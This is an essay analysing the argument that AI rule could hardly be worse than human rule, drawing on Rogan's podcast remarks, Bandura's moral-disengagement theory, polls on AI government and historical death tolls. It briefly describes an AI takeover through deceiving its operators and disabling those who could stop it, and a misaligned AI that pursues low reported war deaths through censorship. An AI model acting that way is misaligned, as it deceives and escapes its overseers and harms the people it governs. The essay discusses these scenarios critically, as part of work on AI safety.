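# The argument that AI could hardly rule worse than humans have

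## What the argument says and what it assumes

Human governments have fought world wars, caused or worsened famines, and ruled badly for long stretches. Some people conclude from this record that an AI could hardly rule worse, and some say so even of an AI with the wrong goals. The argument is part of the debate over AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. It matters there mostly because it affects motivation, since someone who accepts it has less reason to stop an AI from taking power and perhaps some reason to help it.

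In September 2026 Joe Rogan, who hosts one of the most popular podcasts in the United States, put a version of the argument to a guest, the physicist Carlo Rovelli. According to Scribner's report, *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* (2026), Rogan had a "crazy hope" that people would eventually "farm off" the work of government to AI, including foreign relations and possibly decisions about military conflicts. He granted that the idea terrifies people, but he pointed to "the disastrous effects that we've had so far with humans doing it". He asked Rovelli to imagine every international military conflict ending the instant AI took charge of weapons and their use. In the same conversation he called AI taking over the world "horrifying".

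Rogan's complaint about human leaders had a specific basis. He endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, and about six weeks after the Rovelli episode he said that Trump's broken promise to keep the country out of new wars had disappointed Trump's supporters most, according to Raw Story's *Joe Rogan spills on Trump's broken promise that disappointed his supporters most* (2026).

On another episode, according to Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Keeps Sharing Contradictory Takes On AI*, Rogan first predicted that AI would let humanity die off and later proposed it as a government. Those statements do seem contradictory. But the hope and horror he expressed in September need not contradict each other, because he hopes for a handover and dreads a takeover, which are different ways an AI could come to rule. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world without human consent, for instance by deceiving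 the people who run them and disabling anyone who might stop them. In a handover, people deliberately give an AI authority to govern, through a single law or a series of small delegations.

Even if people consent to an AI's rule at first, they may not consent to it later. A government that gives an AI command of its weapons also gives up the ordinary means of taking that command back. If the AI's goals then differ from what the government wanted, people are in roughly the same position as they would be after a takeover.

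Womack (2026), in *Joe Rogan hopes artificial intelligence will take over government, military decisions*, reported for Fox News a reply to Rogan's remark from Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, an organisation that argues for greater human control over AI. "AI is a tool, not a governing authority," she said. She said AI systems have "no soul, no conscience, no moral judgment and no accountability" to Americans, and that humans must always make decisions about war, foreign policy and constitutional rights.

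Kremer did not dispute that humans have governed disastrously. She objects to the kind of thing an AI is, so her objection would apply equally to a machine with an excellent record. That makes it hard to weigh against Rogan's point, because someone thinking of the war dead will want to know how many deaths accountability is worth. But comparing death tolls leaves out accountability, including whether a bad ruler can be removed. Elections, courts and rival politicians remove some bad human rulers, and old age removes the rest. An AI in command of the army might face none of these.

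### The reasoning, premise by premise

Rogan was thinking aloud on a podcast, and he did not lay out an argument. Written out in full, the reasoning that people draw from remarks like his goes as follows:

1. The human record of war, famine and misrule is very bad.
2. That record is the right baseline, meaning the thing with which to compare rule by an AI.
3. Rule by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want, would probably be no worse than the baseline.
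4. So it is acceptable to help such an AI to power, or at least not to resist it.

Rogan asserted that humans have ruled badly and used that record as his standard of comparison. He did not claim that a misaligned AI would do no worse, nor did he recommend helping one. The full argument goes further than anything he said, which is a reason to examine it separately from his remarks.

Few people will deny that the human record is very bad, though it is harder to say how bad. The argument depends much more on the choice of baseline. "The human record" can mean the worst rulers in history, the average government, or, if the question is what people ought to aim for, the best government they could realistically achieve. Suppose that on an invented scale, human extinction scores 0, the worst regimes 10, the average government 50, the best achievable government 75, and the best life people could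 hope for 100. An AI government that scores 30 would be a great improvement on the worst regimes, a serious decline from the average, and a disaster compared with the best achievable government. Someone who says "it could hardly do worse" while thinking of Stalin has shown only that the AI would score above 10.

The claim about misaligned AI has a different weakness: nearly all the evidence people offer for it concerns humans. Historians can estimate how many people human wars have killed, but nobody has a record of AI governments to compare with that estimate. Without one, it is easy to assume that an AI government would kill nobody, or that it would act as the speaker imagines a calm and impartial machine would. An AI might govern better or worse than Stalin, and reading more about Stalin will not settle which. At most, his career illustrates what happens when a ruler with terrible aims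 faces few constraints, which is hardly reassuring about a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

Even if a misaligned AI would rule no worse than humans have, it would not follow that helping it take power is acceptable. If two governments are equally bad, there is no reason to go through the upheaval of replacing one with the other, especially if the replacement is permanent. The claim that AI would be no worse supports indifference at best. It might excuse a person who stays at home while an AI takes power, but justifying active help requires the further claim that AI rule would be better, and by enough to outweigh the risk of being wrong. A person may gamble with their own life on terms they have no right to impose on others, and a change of world government would affect everyone.

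### Which AI the argument is about

Much of the argument's appeal comes from vagueness about the AI. An AI is aligned when it reliably pursues what people would want it to pursue. It can be misaligned without malice, because developers shape modern AI systems largely by training, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and the resulting goal may differ from the one they intended. Suppose a developer wants an AI to keep the peace and rewards it whenever the number of reported battle deaths falls. The AI may end up pursuing a low number of reported deaths, which it can achieve through censorship as well as diplomacy. The difference may hardly show while the AI only advises a foreign ministry, but it becomes crucial once the AI controls both the army and the press.

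An aligned AI would compare well with human government almost by definition. That leaves open whether people should give up governing themselves even in exchange for better results, and how anyone could confirm the alignment beforehand. The 2026 dispute over handing power to a trustworthy AI concerns this case, as does Kremer's objection. The claim that a misaligned AI would do no worse is irrelevant, because nobody is proposing rule by such an AI.

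If the AI's values are unknown, letting it rule is a gamble, and the odds needed to justify it depend on the baseline. Suppose that, on the invented scale, the AI governs at 60 if it is aligned and causes extinction, scored at 0, if it is not. If *p* is the probability that it is aligned, the expected score is 60*p*. Matching the average human government, at 50, requires a *p* of at least 50/60, or about 83 percent, while matching the worst regimes, at 10, requires only about 17 percent. No probability makes the gamble as good as the best achievable government, at 75. The figures are made up and the two outcomes are cruder than reality, but the pattern does not depend on them. By moving the baseline from the average government to the worst one, a speaker can make a reckless bet look prudent without learning anything new about the AI.

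The same calculation shows that AI rule can be a bad bet even if it would probably turn out better than human rule. If *p* is 70 percent, the AI will probably score 60, against 50 for the average human government. But its expected score is only 42, because the less likely outcome is so bad.

If people know that the AI is misaligned, the supporter can no longer count on the chance that it wants what people want. The supporter must instead claim that its particular wrong goals, backed by great power, would still leave people at least as well off as human rulers do. That claim is not always absurd, because misalignment comes in degrees. An AI whose only fault was caring somewhat too much about road safety might govern better than many cabinets. But the supporter then has to explain which goals the AI has and what it would do with them, and evidence of human misrule, such as the atrocities of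 the twentieth century and the wars of the twenty-first, can't establish either.

Rogan never says what the AI would want, so his remark is about an AI of unknown values. But he makes it attractive by describing all wars ending at once, which fits an aligned AI. This is probably how people come to confuse the versions of the argument in ordinary conversation. "It could hardly do worse" is close to a truism about an aligned AI, and speakers then apply the same words to an AI that nobody has reason to trust.

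### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

The work of Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist, may help explain why someone who would be appalled by a human tyrant would feel relaxed about a mechanical one. Bandura spent decades studying how people with ordinary moral standards come to do cruel things or go along with them. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, starts from self-censure. People adopt standards of right and wrong, watch their own conduct, and judge it against those standards and the circumstances. They feel satisfaction and a sense of worth when they live up to the standards, and condemn themselves when they violate them. Because people can foresee this self-condemnation, it mainly deters them from violating the standards in the first place.

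The standards have no effect unless something activates them, which is how Bandura explains why people with the same moral standards behave so differently. He cites research on adolescents who differed widely in delinquency but not in their abstract moral values, and he attributes the difference to how easily they set those values aside. "Almost everyone is virtuous at the abstract level," he writes. He calls the ways in which people switch off self-censure "moral disengagement", and he describes eight of them, grouped by the point at which they act.

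| What people reinterpret | How they do it | One of Bandura's examples |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct itself | Moral justification, euphemistic labels, advantageous comparison | Bombing missions become "servicing the target" |
| Their own part in it | Displacing responsibility onto an authority, or diffusing it through a group | Nazi prison commandants said they were carrying out orders |
| The effects | Ignoring, minimising or disbelieving the harm | An arms dealer avoids learning what buyers do with the weapons |
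| The victims | Dehumanising them, or blaming them for what happens to them | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" |

Bandura considers the most effective methods to be those that reinterpret the conduct itself. A soldier can escape blame by saying he only followed orders, but he can be proud of what he does if he believes he is saving a people from slavery.

One of these methods is advantageous comparison, which makes a harm look acceptable by setting it beside a worse one. Bandura explains this by what he calls the contrast principle, that how people see conduct depends on what they compare it with. The more flagrant the other cruelty, the more benevolent their own appears. Terrorists compare their attacks with the widespread cruelties suffered by the people they identify with, and see themselves as martyrs. Defenders of the American war in Vietnam played down the massive destruction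 there by presenting the intervention as a rescue from Communist enslavement. When a politician breaks the law, apologists bring up what a rival administration did. People who take up violence point out that France and the United States won their democracies by violence too.

The clearest example is Frank Terpil, a weapons dealer who supplied despots after being disgraced at the Central Intelligence Agency. When an interviewer asked whether he had qualms about supplying torture equipment to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, Terpil said he was sure the people at Dow Chemical had not thought about the consequences of selling napalm. He doubted that they felt any more responsible for its use than he did for the use of his equipment.

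Such comparisons usually rest on an argument about total suffering, which Bandura divides into two judgements. People first judge that non-violent options would not bring about the change they want, and then that the harm they intend will prevent more suffering than it causes. The case for tolerating a misaligned AI can take much the same form. Its supporter decides that human government is beyond repair, which rules out reform, and then that rule by a machine, whatever its faults, will spare more people than it hurts. Bandura calls this kind of calculation "quite slippery" in particular cases. The future is uncertain, human judgement is prone to bias, and people have a lot of freedom in deciding how grave a threat is.

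Bandura's theory about perpetrators can also apply to someone who merely shrugs at the idea of an AI takeover, because the apologists in his example broke no law and only excused somebody else. He also stresses how many respectable people a large harm requires. Terpil depended on manufacturers, shippers, officials who issued export licences, and banks that laundered the money, and each could think of their own share as legitimate business. An AI that came to power with human help would also need engineers, investors and officials, along with a public that did not object. Once it governed, anyone who carried out its decisions could use another excuse Bandura describes and say that the machine had decided.

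Bandura's article offers weaker evidence for advantageous comparison than for some related mechanisms. For euphemism, he cites an experimental finding that people behave much more cruelly when an assault has a sanitised label. For comparison, he relies on cases like those above, which cannot show whether the comparison changed anyone's mind or only justified a decision already made. Terpil would presumably have sold to Amin even if Dow Chemical had never existed. Testing whether a worse example shifts judgement requires experiments in which only some people see the example.

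### Telling a fair comparison from an excuse

Bandura defines moral disengagement by listing its mechanisms, but the list gives no way to tell excuses from honest comparisons. People often have good reasons to compare harms. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg seriously injures the patient, but can rightly defend the amputation by pointing out that leaving the leg would be worse.

A comparison of this kind is sound evidence when it meets three conditions. Both options must be real, so that rejecting one means getting the other. The baseline must be fair, which normally means what would happen otherwise, not the most horrible thing available. The comparison must also estimate the outcomes of both options, including unlikely ones that would be very bad. A comparison that meets none of these conditions and only makes a harm feel smaller is disengagement. Many real comparisons will fall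 in between, with one condition met and another in doubt.

Terpil's comparison with Dow fails because he was choosing whether to sell to Amin, and Dow's production of napalm has no bearing on that choice.

Bandura's article also contains a comparison that passes, although he tells the story as an example of moral courage. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed some 500 Vietnamese villagers, a helicopter pilot named Thompson landed in the line of fire and ordered his gunner to shoot at approaching American troops if they tried to harm a family he was protecting. Threatening to kill soldiers on one's own side is ordinarily terrible, but Thompson was justified by the worse alternative, because the family had minutes to live if he did nothing. He did not have to guess at that outcome, since he had just watched a soldier kill a wounded girl, and an officer he asked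 to help the villagers had offered them a hand grenade.

By the same standard, Rogan's remark is incomplete. It leaves out the options between human government and government by AI. The United States already uses AI in military operations and in making policy while keeping humans accountable within the chain of command, as Scribner notes. A country could go much further in that direction, or turn back, without handing over the decision to fight. Rogan also compares AI with what humans have done "so far", which leaves out anything they might learn to do better. And he assumes the outcome when he says it would be wonderful *if* all conflicts ended at once. That is enough to express a hope, but anyone arguing for giving an AI command of weapons would have to estimate how likely the wars are to end and what else the AI might do with that command.

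A bad example is evidence about an option only if removing the example would change what one should expect from that option. Without the history of human war, people would have less reason to be dissatisfied with human government, but their estimate of how a misaligned AI would treat them would be the same, so that history is evidence about human government and not about the AI. If they feel calmer about the AI after hearing about the Somme, it is not because they have learned anything about the AI.

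Giving the argument a psychological name does not justify dismissing it. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of teaching notes on Bandura's theory, points out that reasoning plausibly plays a part in most, if not all, of his mechanisms. Someone who disengages has often produced an argument along the way, and an argument can be correct whatever motive a person had for finding it. Calling the case for AI rule an advantageous comparison raises a suspicion about why it persuades people, but whether it is true depends on the options, the baseline and the likely outcomes.

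The suspicion also applies in the other direction. A corrupt government could defend itself by comparing its rule to human extinction caused by a machine, which would make almost any corruption look tolerable. Its citizens would be right to answer that they had asked for a different alternative.

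## A poll that offered young Americans rule by AI

Almost a year before Rogan described his "crazy hope", the polling company Rasmussen Reports put similar proposals to 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. It surveyed them by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois, sponsored the poll. According to Rasmussen's article, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41 percent would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy. Thirty-six percent would let an AI determine the rights of individuals and families, and 35 percent would let one control all of the world's largest militaries to reduce the number of people who die from war.

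More people opposed each proposal than supported it, and strong opponents far outnumbered strong supporters. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full results, in percent:

| Proposal | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most public policy | 20 | 21 | 15 | 34 | 10 |
| AI determines people's rights | 15 | 21 | 18 | 38 | 9 |
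| AI controls the largest militaries | 15 | 20 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Rasmussen's article puts strong support for the policy proposal at 21 percent and strong opposition at 35, each a point higher than in the toplines. Rounding may explain the difference, and the totals are the same in both, at 41 percent in favour and 49 percent against. A report in The Washington Times (2025) contains a larger discrepancy. It cites observers who said that at least six in ten respondents opposed the proposals, but opposition ranged from 49 to 56 percent. The six-in-ten figure is roughly right only if people who were not sure are counted as opponents.

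Support varied a good deal between groups. Adding together the strong and moderate supporters in the breakdown that Rasmussen Reports published gives these percentages:

| Group | Most public policy | People's rights | Largest militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Moderates | 45 | 34 | 33 |
| Liberals | 28 | 25 | 24 |
| Men | 46 | 39 | 38 |
| Women | 37 | 32 | 32 |
| Aged 18–24 | 48 | 39 | 40 |
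| Aged 25–29 | 53 | 42 | 37 |
| Aged 30–34 | 36 | 34 | 32 |
| Aged 35–39 | 27 | 28 | 30 |

The margin of error is 3 points for the whole sample and larger for any subgroup. The 5-point gap on policy between the two youngest groups could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 53 percent among people in their late twenties to 27 percent among those in their late thirties could hardly be. Ideology mattered much more than party. Republicans supported the policy proposal only slightly more than Democrats did, 46 percent to 42 percent, and that gap could be due to chance.

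### The wording of the questions

Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) shows that respondents read introductory text before each proposal. Before the policy proposal, they read about significant advances in AI, and then that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. The proposal on rights followed a sentence about dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The military proposal followed a reminder that conflicts continue to rage around the world, including in Ukraine. All three proposals began with the condition "If AI continues to improve", and the military proposal also gave the AI the humane purpose of reducing war deaths.

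The poll's wording mentioned no risks. The pollsters did not tell respondents that the AI might make mistakes, that its owners might build it to serve themselves, or that it might pursue something other than what people wanted. They also did not say whether anyone could take the authority back. So they supplied a low baseline for human government and a hopeful description of the AI, which together make the argument for AI rule look easy.

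A preamble like this can remind people of a complaint just before they answer and give them a standard for judging the proposal. It may also make an unusual opinion seem more respectable, since "many Americans" share the dissatisfaction and "some" already suggest a larger role for AI. Most of the sample had probably never thought about an AI government, so they had little else to base an answer on. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a guide to opinion research on the subject, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions.

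But wording alone is unlikely to explain the whole 41 percent. Some of the language may have reduced support. "Take power away from most human lawmakers" sounds like a coup, and a gentler phrase might have attracted more people. The preamble is also unlikely to have produced the large differences between groups by itself, because everyone read the same one, although conservatives may have found its complaints about government more persuasive than liberals did. At least a third of respondents strongly opposed each proposal, even after reading only reasons to favour it.

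To find out how much the wording mattered, the pollsters would have needed a split-sample test, which randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2019 survey in which each respondent saw one of three statements, picked at random, saying that AI, robots, or both require careful management. Because the versions are assigned at random, any difference in the answers beyond sampling error must come from the wording.

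The Heartland poll could have shown half its respondents the policy proposal with the complaint about politicians and the other half the proposal without it. If 41 percent of the first half and a hypothetical 30 percent of the second had said yes, the complaint would have raised support by about 11 points. With 748 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 5 points, so the existing sample was large enough to detect an 11-point effect.

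A fuller test would also vary what people read about the AI. One group would read the complaint about politicians, another a sentence about a serious risk from the AI, a third both, and a fourth neither. This would show whether criticism of politicians still increases support for an AI after people have read about the risk. With about 374 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 7 points, so a larger sample would be better. As it is, nobody knows how many of the 41 percent would have supported the proposal on its own.

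### How the sponsor read the answers

The Heartland Institute (2025) announced a "shocking new poll" in which many young voters were ready to give AI unprecedented authority. Donald Kendal, who directs the institute's Emerging Issues Center, told Rasmussen that he saw an "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans, and called this trend incredibly dangerous for a society that values personal liberty. He suggested that many supporters think so little of existing institutions that they ask of AI rule, "how could it get any worse".

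That is almost exactly the argument that AI could hardly rule worse than humans have, but it is Kendal's guess at what respondents were thinking. Rasmussen's questionnaire did not ask supporters for their reasons. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, drew a similar conclusion, telling The Washington Times that the results show more about dissatisfaction with human government than about optimism over technology. He pointed to other polling in which teenagers were pessimistic about social media. Both men may be right, but the answers are poor evidence for their view. Immediately before asking the question, the pollsters told respondents that Americans were unhappy with their government, which could have drawn out a dissatisfaction that played little part in their views before the poll.

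### Better decisions and the right to make them

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, has asked a related question in several countries over multiple rounds of its Global Dialogues. In *How the World Lives with AI*, it reports that 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The figure has been fairly steady, and was 36.6 percent in the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

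This does not confirm the Heartland result, although the percentages are close, because people can believe that an AI would make better decisions without wanting it to decide for them. When the researchers asked in the ninth round how people would most like their communities to handle decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and 49.7 percent chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves.

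The 3.7 percent counts people who preferred AI rule to the other options on the list, and others might tolerate it without preferring it. The question was also about community decisions, not national government. Only 8.4 percent wanted a human to decide for them, so much of the reluctance seems to be about handing over decisions to anyone.

Two other results from that round are more informative because the researchers asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected. For these people, a better record would not be enough to justify letting AI decide. Kremer's objection to Rogan would likewise apply to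 a machine that governed well.

The project recruited participants online through Prolific, a service that finds people for studies, and 67 percent were under 35. They are therefore not a reliable measure of global opinion, but their reluctance cannot simply reflect the caution of older people who rarely use the technology.

### Whether 58 percent trust chatbots more than politicians

A more striking and more widely quoted figure from the same organisation appears in Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which states that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The figure seems to come from two separate ratings rather than from asking people to choose between the two. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding specialist, reports in *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* that 58 percent of participants in the fourth round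 trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same two figures and calls the comparison "a bit of an apples-to-oranges" one. Separate ratings would also fit the method that the Collective Intelligence Project describes for its other trust comparisons in *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, where it asked about each actor and then compared the percentages.

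The two ratings don't show how many people trust chatbots more than their representatives. Fifty-eight percent trust chatbots and 28 percent trust their representatives, but some people may be in both groups. If everyone who trusts their representatives also trusts chatbots, then 30 percent trust chatbots but not their representatives. If the groups don't overlap, the figure is 58 percent. People who trust both, or neither, could trust either one more. The ratings therefore establish only that at least 30 percent trust chatbots more.

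The figure for chatbots also varies. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports 50 percent across three rounds in 2025.

Trusting a chatbot to act in one's interests is different from wanting it to govern. A person may be thinking of help with a tax form or a lonely evening, and can close the window if the help is bad. The people in these surveys also trusted AI companies much less than chatbots. *How the World Lives with AI* puts trust at 55 percent for chatbots and about 34 percent for AI companies. Anyone who hands government to an AI will probably be relying on a company that built it.

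### Surveys that separate help from control

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) distinguished more sharply between advice and rule. It analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. They were asked how far they would support AI helping members of parliament take better decisions over the next few years, and how far they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" in the same period. The question's introduction mentioned the advancement of AI but contained no complaint about politicians.

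On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), British respondents averaged 2.12 for help from AI and 1.40 for replacement by AI. The Japanese averages were closer together, at 2.48 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents rejected replacement outright, and almost half rejected even help.

Comparing these results with the American ones does not isolate the effect of wording, because Pickering and colleagues surveyed adults of all ages in other countries a year earlier and excluded people who answered "don't know". The word "robots" may also have put some people off. The study does show that, at least in Britain, pollsters can get very different answers by asking about help rather than control. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), a later article by the same researchers, found that people in both countries were relatively open to AI handling routine administration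 but less so when decisions were complex or called for discretion.

Americans make a similar distinction when the decisions are concrete. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. According to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent said AI should play no part. Yet 46 percent expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest.

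The Rutgers results contrast with the Heartland poll's, since a government that controls most public policy makes rules for parole and medical care. Age explains some of the difference, because the Rutgers sample included people over 40, and the answer options probably explain some too. People in the Rutgers survey could choose to let AI assist without deciding, and 34 percent did so for hiring. A respondent in the Heartland poll who liked AI advice could only support a transfer of power, oppose it, or say they were not sure.

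Coverage of an older European poll blurred the same distinction. In 2019, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven countries. In *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, the World Economic Forum first says that a quarter would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians, and later that a quarter would prefer AI to "guide" decisions, which is quite different. The poll is mainly of historical interest because it predates the chatbots that most people now have in mind.

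### Disillusionment and comfort with AI

In the Heartland poll, Rasmussen Reports recorded support for AI control of policy from 57 percent of those who strongly approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, against 24 percent of those who strongly disapproved. If contempt for politicians were driving people towards AI, support should have been highest among those who thought worst of the people in power. One possible explanation, from Kendal, is that conservatives are more cynical about institutions and readier for radical reform. A voter can admire a president and despise Congress, the courts and the civil service. But if Kendal is right, the support reflects hostility to institutions rather than the general despair over human rulers that the argument relies on.

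The British and Japanese data also give little support to the idea that distrust of government leads people to favour rule by AI. In Britain, trust in government had no significant relationship with support for replacing politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to see AI replace them, by about 0.05 on the five-point scale for each step on a seven-point scale of trust. Attitudes to AI were better predictors in both countries. People who thought AI beneficial, or felt they knew how it could help them, were more supportive, and those who feared it were less so. These correlations cannot prove what changed anyone's mind, but they suggest that feeling comfortable with AI matters at least as much as feeling let down by humans.

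Dissatisfaction is common. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7 percent said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. But most of them still seemed to want a part in deciding. 77.2 percent said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a community decision would affect their household.

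The surveys are stronger evidence of interest in AI as an adviser than of a wish to be ruled by it, and in Britain even the interest in advice is weak. A minority of young American voters will say yes to AI rule, including the fifth who strongly support it for policy. The poll doesn't show how firmly they hold that view, because the pollsters described the proposal in flattering terms and offered no alternative.

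None of these surveys asked about rule by a misaligned AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. A Rasmussen Reports poll for Heartland in the spring of 2025 found that 72 percent of likely voters of all ages were very or somewhat concerned about AI. But a person can worry about AI in general and still imagine a benevolent one when a pollster presents AI rule as a way to end war. To learn whether anyone accepts the argument in its full form, a pollster would have to tell people that the AI's goals differ from the public's and that nobody could remove it, then ask whether they would still prefer it to their current politicians.

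## What the human record of war and misrule contains

Any count of the dead supports the premise that the human record is very bad. The premise that this record is the right baseline for judging an AI is harder to defend, because the record also includes long periods, and many countries, in which governments killed hardly anyone. It doesn't include a large nuclear war, which may be the worst thing human rulers could still do.

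### Three catastrophes

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) compiles low, middle and high estimates of the dead in 565 conflicts since the first century. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million rural deaths in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China rapidly. The shares below are these estimates divided by the number of people alive at the time.

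| Catastrophe | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 8–36 million | 3–15 percent |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 48–85 million | 2.1–3.7 percent |
| Great Leap Forward famine, 1959–61 | 16.5–45 million | 0.5–1.5 percent |

Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate for the Second World War is 73 million deaths, or about 3 percent of the world's population. Their middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion is 13 million, or 5.4 percent of a much smaller world population, but they doubt that figure. Historians long inferred the toll from a fall in the population that Chinese tax officials counted, and some of that fall may reflect a shortage of officials after the rebellion. The true toll could be ten times smaller, or about half a percent of the world's population.

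The Chinese famine is recent enough for better evidence, yet researchers' estimates of the death toll still differ by tens of millions. One calculation, in the Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old*, projects China's pre-1959 population growth forward to 1962 and gets 711 million people. The official figure for that year was about 659 million, some 52 million fewer. Many of the missing people were never born, because starving people have fewer children. Subtracting the missing births leaves 36 million deaths, but a different assumption about normal birth or death rates would change that result by millions.

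The famine belongs in a record of misrule because China had enough food. Meng and colleagues found that the countryside kept enough grain, on average, to avoid a severe famine. But the government set grain quotas in advance, did not adjust them to the actual harvest, and took larger shares from more productive regions. More people died where food production per head was higher, a pattern the researchers found only in the famine years.

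### Totals for the twentieth century

R. J. Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, spent years counting what he called democide, meaning murder by governments. It includes genocide, massacres, deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines, but not deaths in battle. His *20th Century Democide* draws on more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources. For each of 219 regimes or groups, Rummel worked out the lowest and highest plausible totals and chose a cautious figure between them. These figures add up to nearly 170 million murders between 1900 and 1987, or 203 million deaths including the battle dead. He thought the murders alone could conceivably approach 360 million.

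Rummel later raised his estimate, mostly by reclassifying deaths that historians already knew about. He had counted none of the deaths in Mao's famine as murder, but later added 38 million of them. He also added 50 million for colonial rule, where he had previously counted 870,000. His website, also titled *20th Century Democide*, gives the new total for the whole century as 262 million, up from 174 million. Adding his estimate of battle deaths brings the total to nearly 300 million.

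Matthew White, a law librarian, counted differently. His online database of atrocities has supplied figures to 45 books and more than 80 scholarly articles, according to his publisher's page, Canongate's *Matthew White*. He collects published estimates for an event and often takes the median, or middle value. A single extreme estimate has little effect on the median, but the result can still be wrong if many of the estimates are unsupported. *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology*, a critical essay on his work, objects to his figure of 17 million deaths for the conquests of Tamerlane, the fourteenth-century warlord. That figure is the median of eight published estimates, and the critic looked at such sources and found none that explained how its author knew.

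For the twentieth century, where the evidence is better, White's total was 188 million. *The deadly century*, a short table of causes of death, gives the same number for "war, genocide, tyranny, and manmade famine" and puts deaths from all causes at 4.13 billion. By that reckoning, rulers and wars caused 5 percent of all deaths in the century using White's total, or 7 percent using Rummel's revised one. Milton Leitenberg's total in *Deaths in wars and conflicts in the 20th century* (2006) was between the two, at 231 million, and included famine and disease that resulted from war.

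People often repeat these totals without the definitions. Green Left Weekly's *SHOCKFACTS* (2005), citing White's website, reported that 200 million people had died "as a result of war", though the five wars it listed add up to only about 76 million. Battle deaths make up a sixth of Rummel's original total of 203 million. Rogan hopes that an AI in charge of weapons would end all military conflicts. Ending them would not have prevented the famine in China in 1960, but it would probably have prevented some of the killing outside battle, since Rummel found that governments commit most mass murders during or just after wars and revolutions.

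### The latest figures

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a widely used source on organised violence, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946, and eight conflicts between states, also the most on record (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). About 244,600 people died in organised violence, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 of them. Another 76,500 died in what the programme calls one-sided violence, attacks on civilians by armed groups or governments. That figure rose more than fivefold in a year, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary force took the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

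Even for so recent a year, the counts differ. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, uses the programme's data and gives more than 255,000 deaths.

Organised violence killed about 3 of every 100,000 people alive in 2025, one of the worst years since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Both world wars were far deadlier, and during the Second the yearly average was over 500 per 100,000. Someone who pictures the 1940s when thinking of human rule is therefore picturing a death rate more than a hundred times the present one.

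### The other side of the record

A comparison of rulers should also include what people gained under them. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that life expectancy at birth was about 30 for most of human history and is now above 70 worldwide. Much of that gain comes from more children surviving. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, compared with about one in 27 today.

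According to *The deadly century*, smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than White's total for war, tyranny and man-made famine together. The World Health Organization stepped up a vaccination campaign in 1967, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Governments paid for the campaign, kept it going through wars and let foreign vaccinators in, though they didn't invent the vaccine.

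Most people also live under governments that do not massacre them. Rustad's 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, so some 160 countries had none. One-sided violence in 2025 killed about one person in 107,000, and many of the killers belonged to paramilitary forces, not governments. But the Uppsala programme leaves out killings in custody, and several of the 35 countries are very populous. Not massacring people is a low standard for a government. Still, billions of people can expect that their government won't try to kill them this year, and a fair description of human rule has to include them.

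Pinker says that political freedom has also spread since the 1970s, when the world had only 33 democracies, but that democracy peaked about twenty years ago and has declined since.

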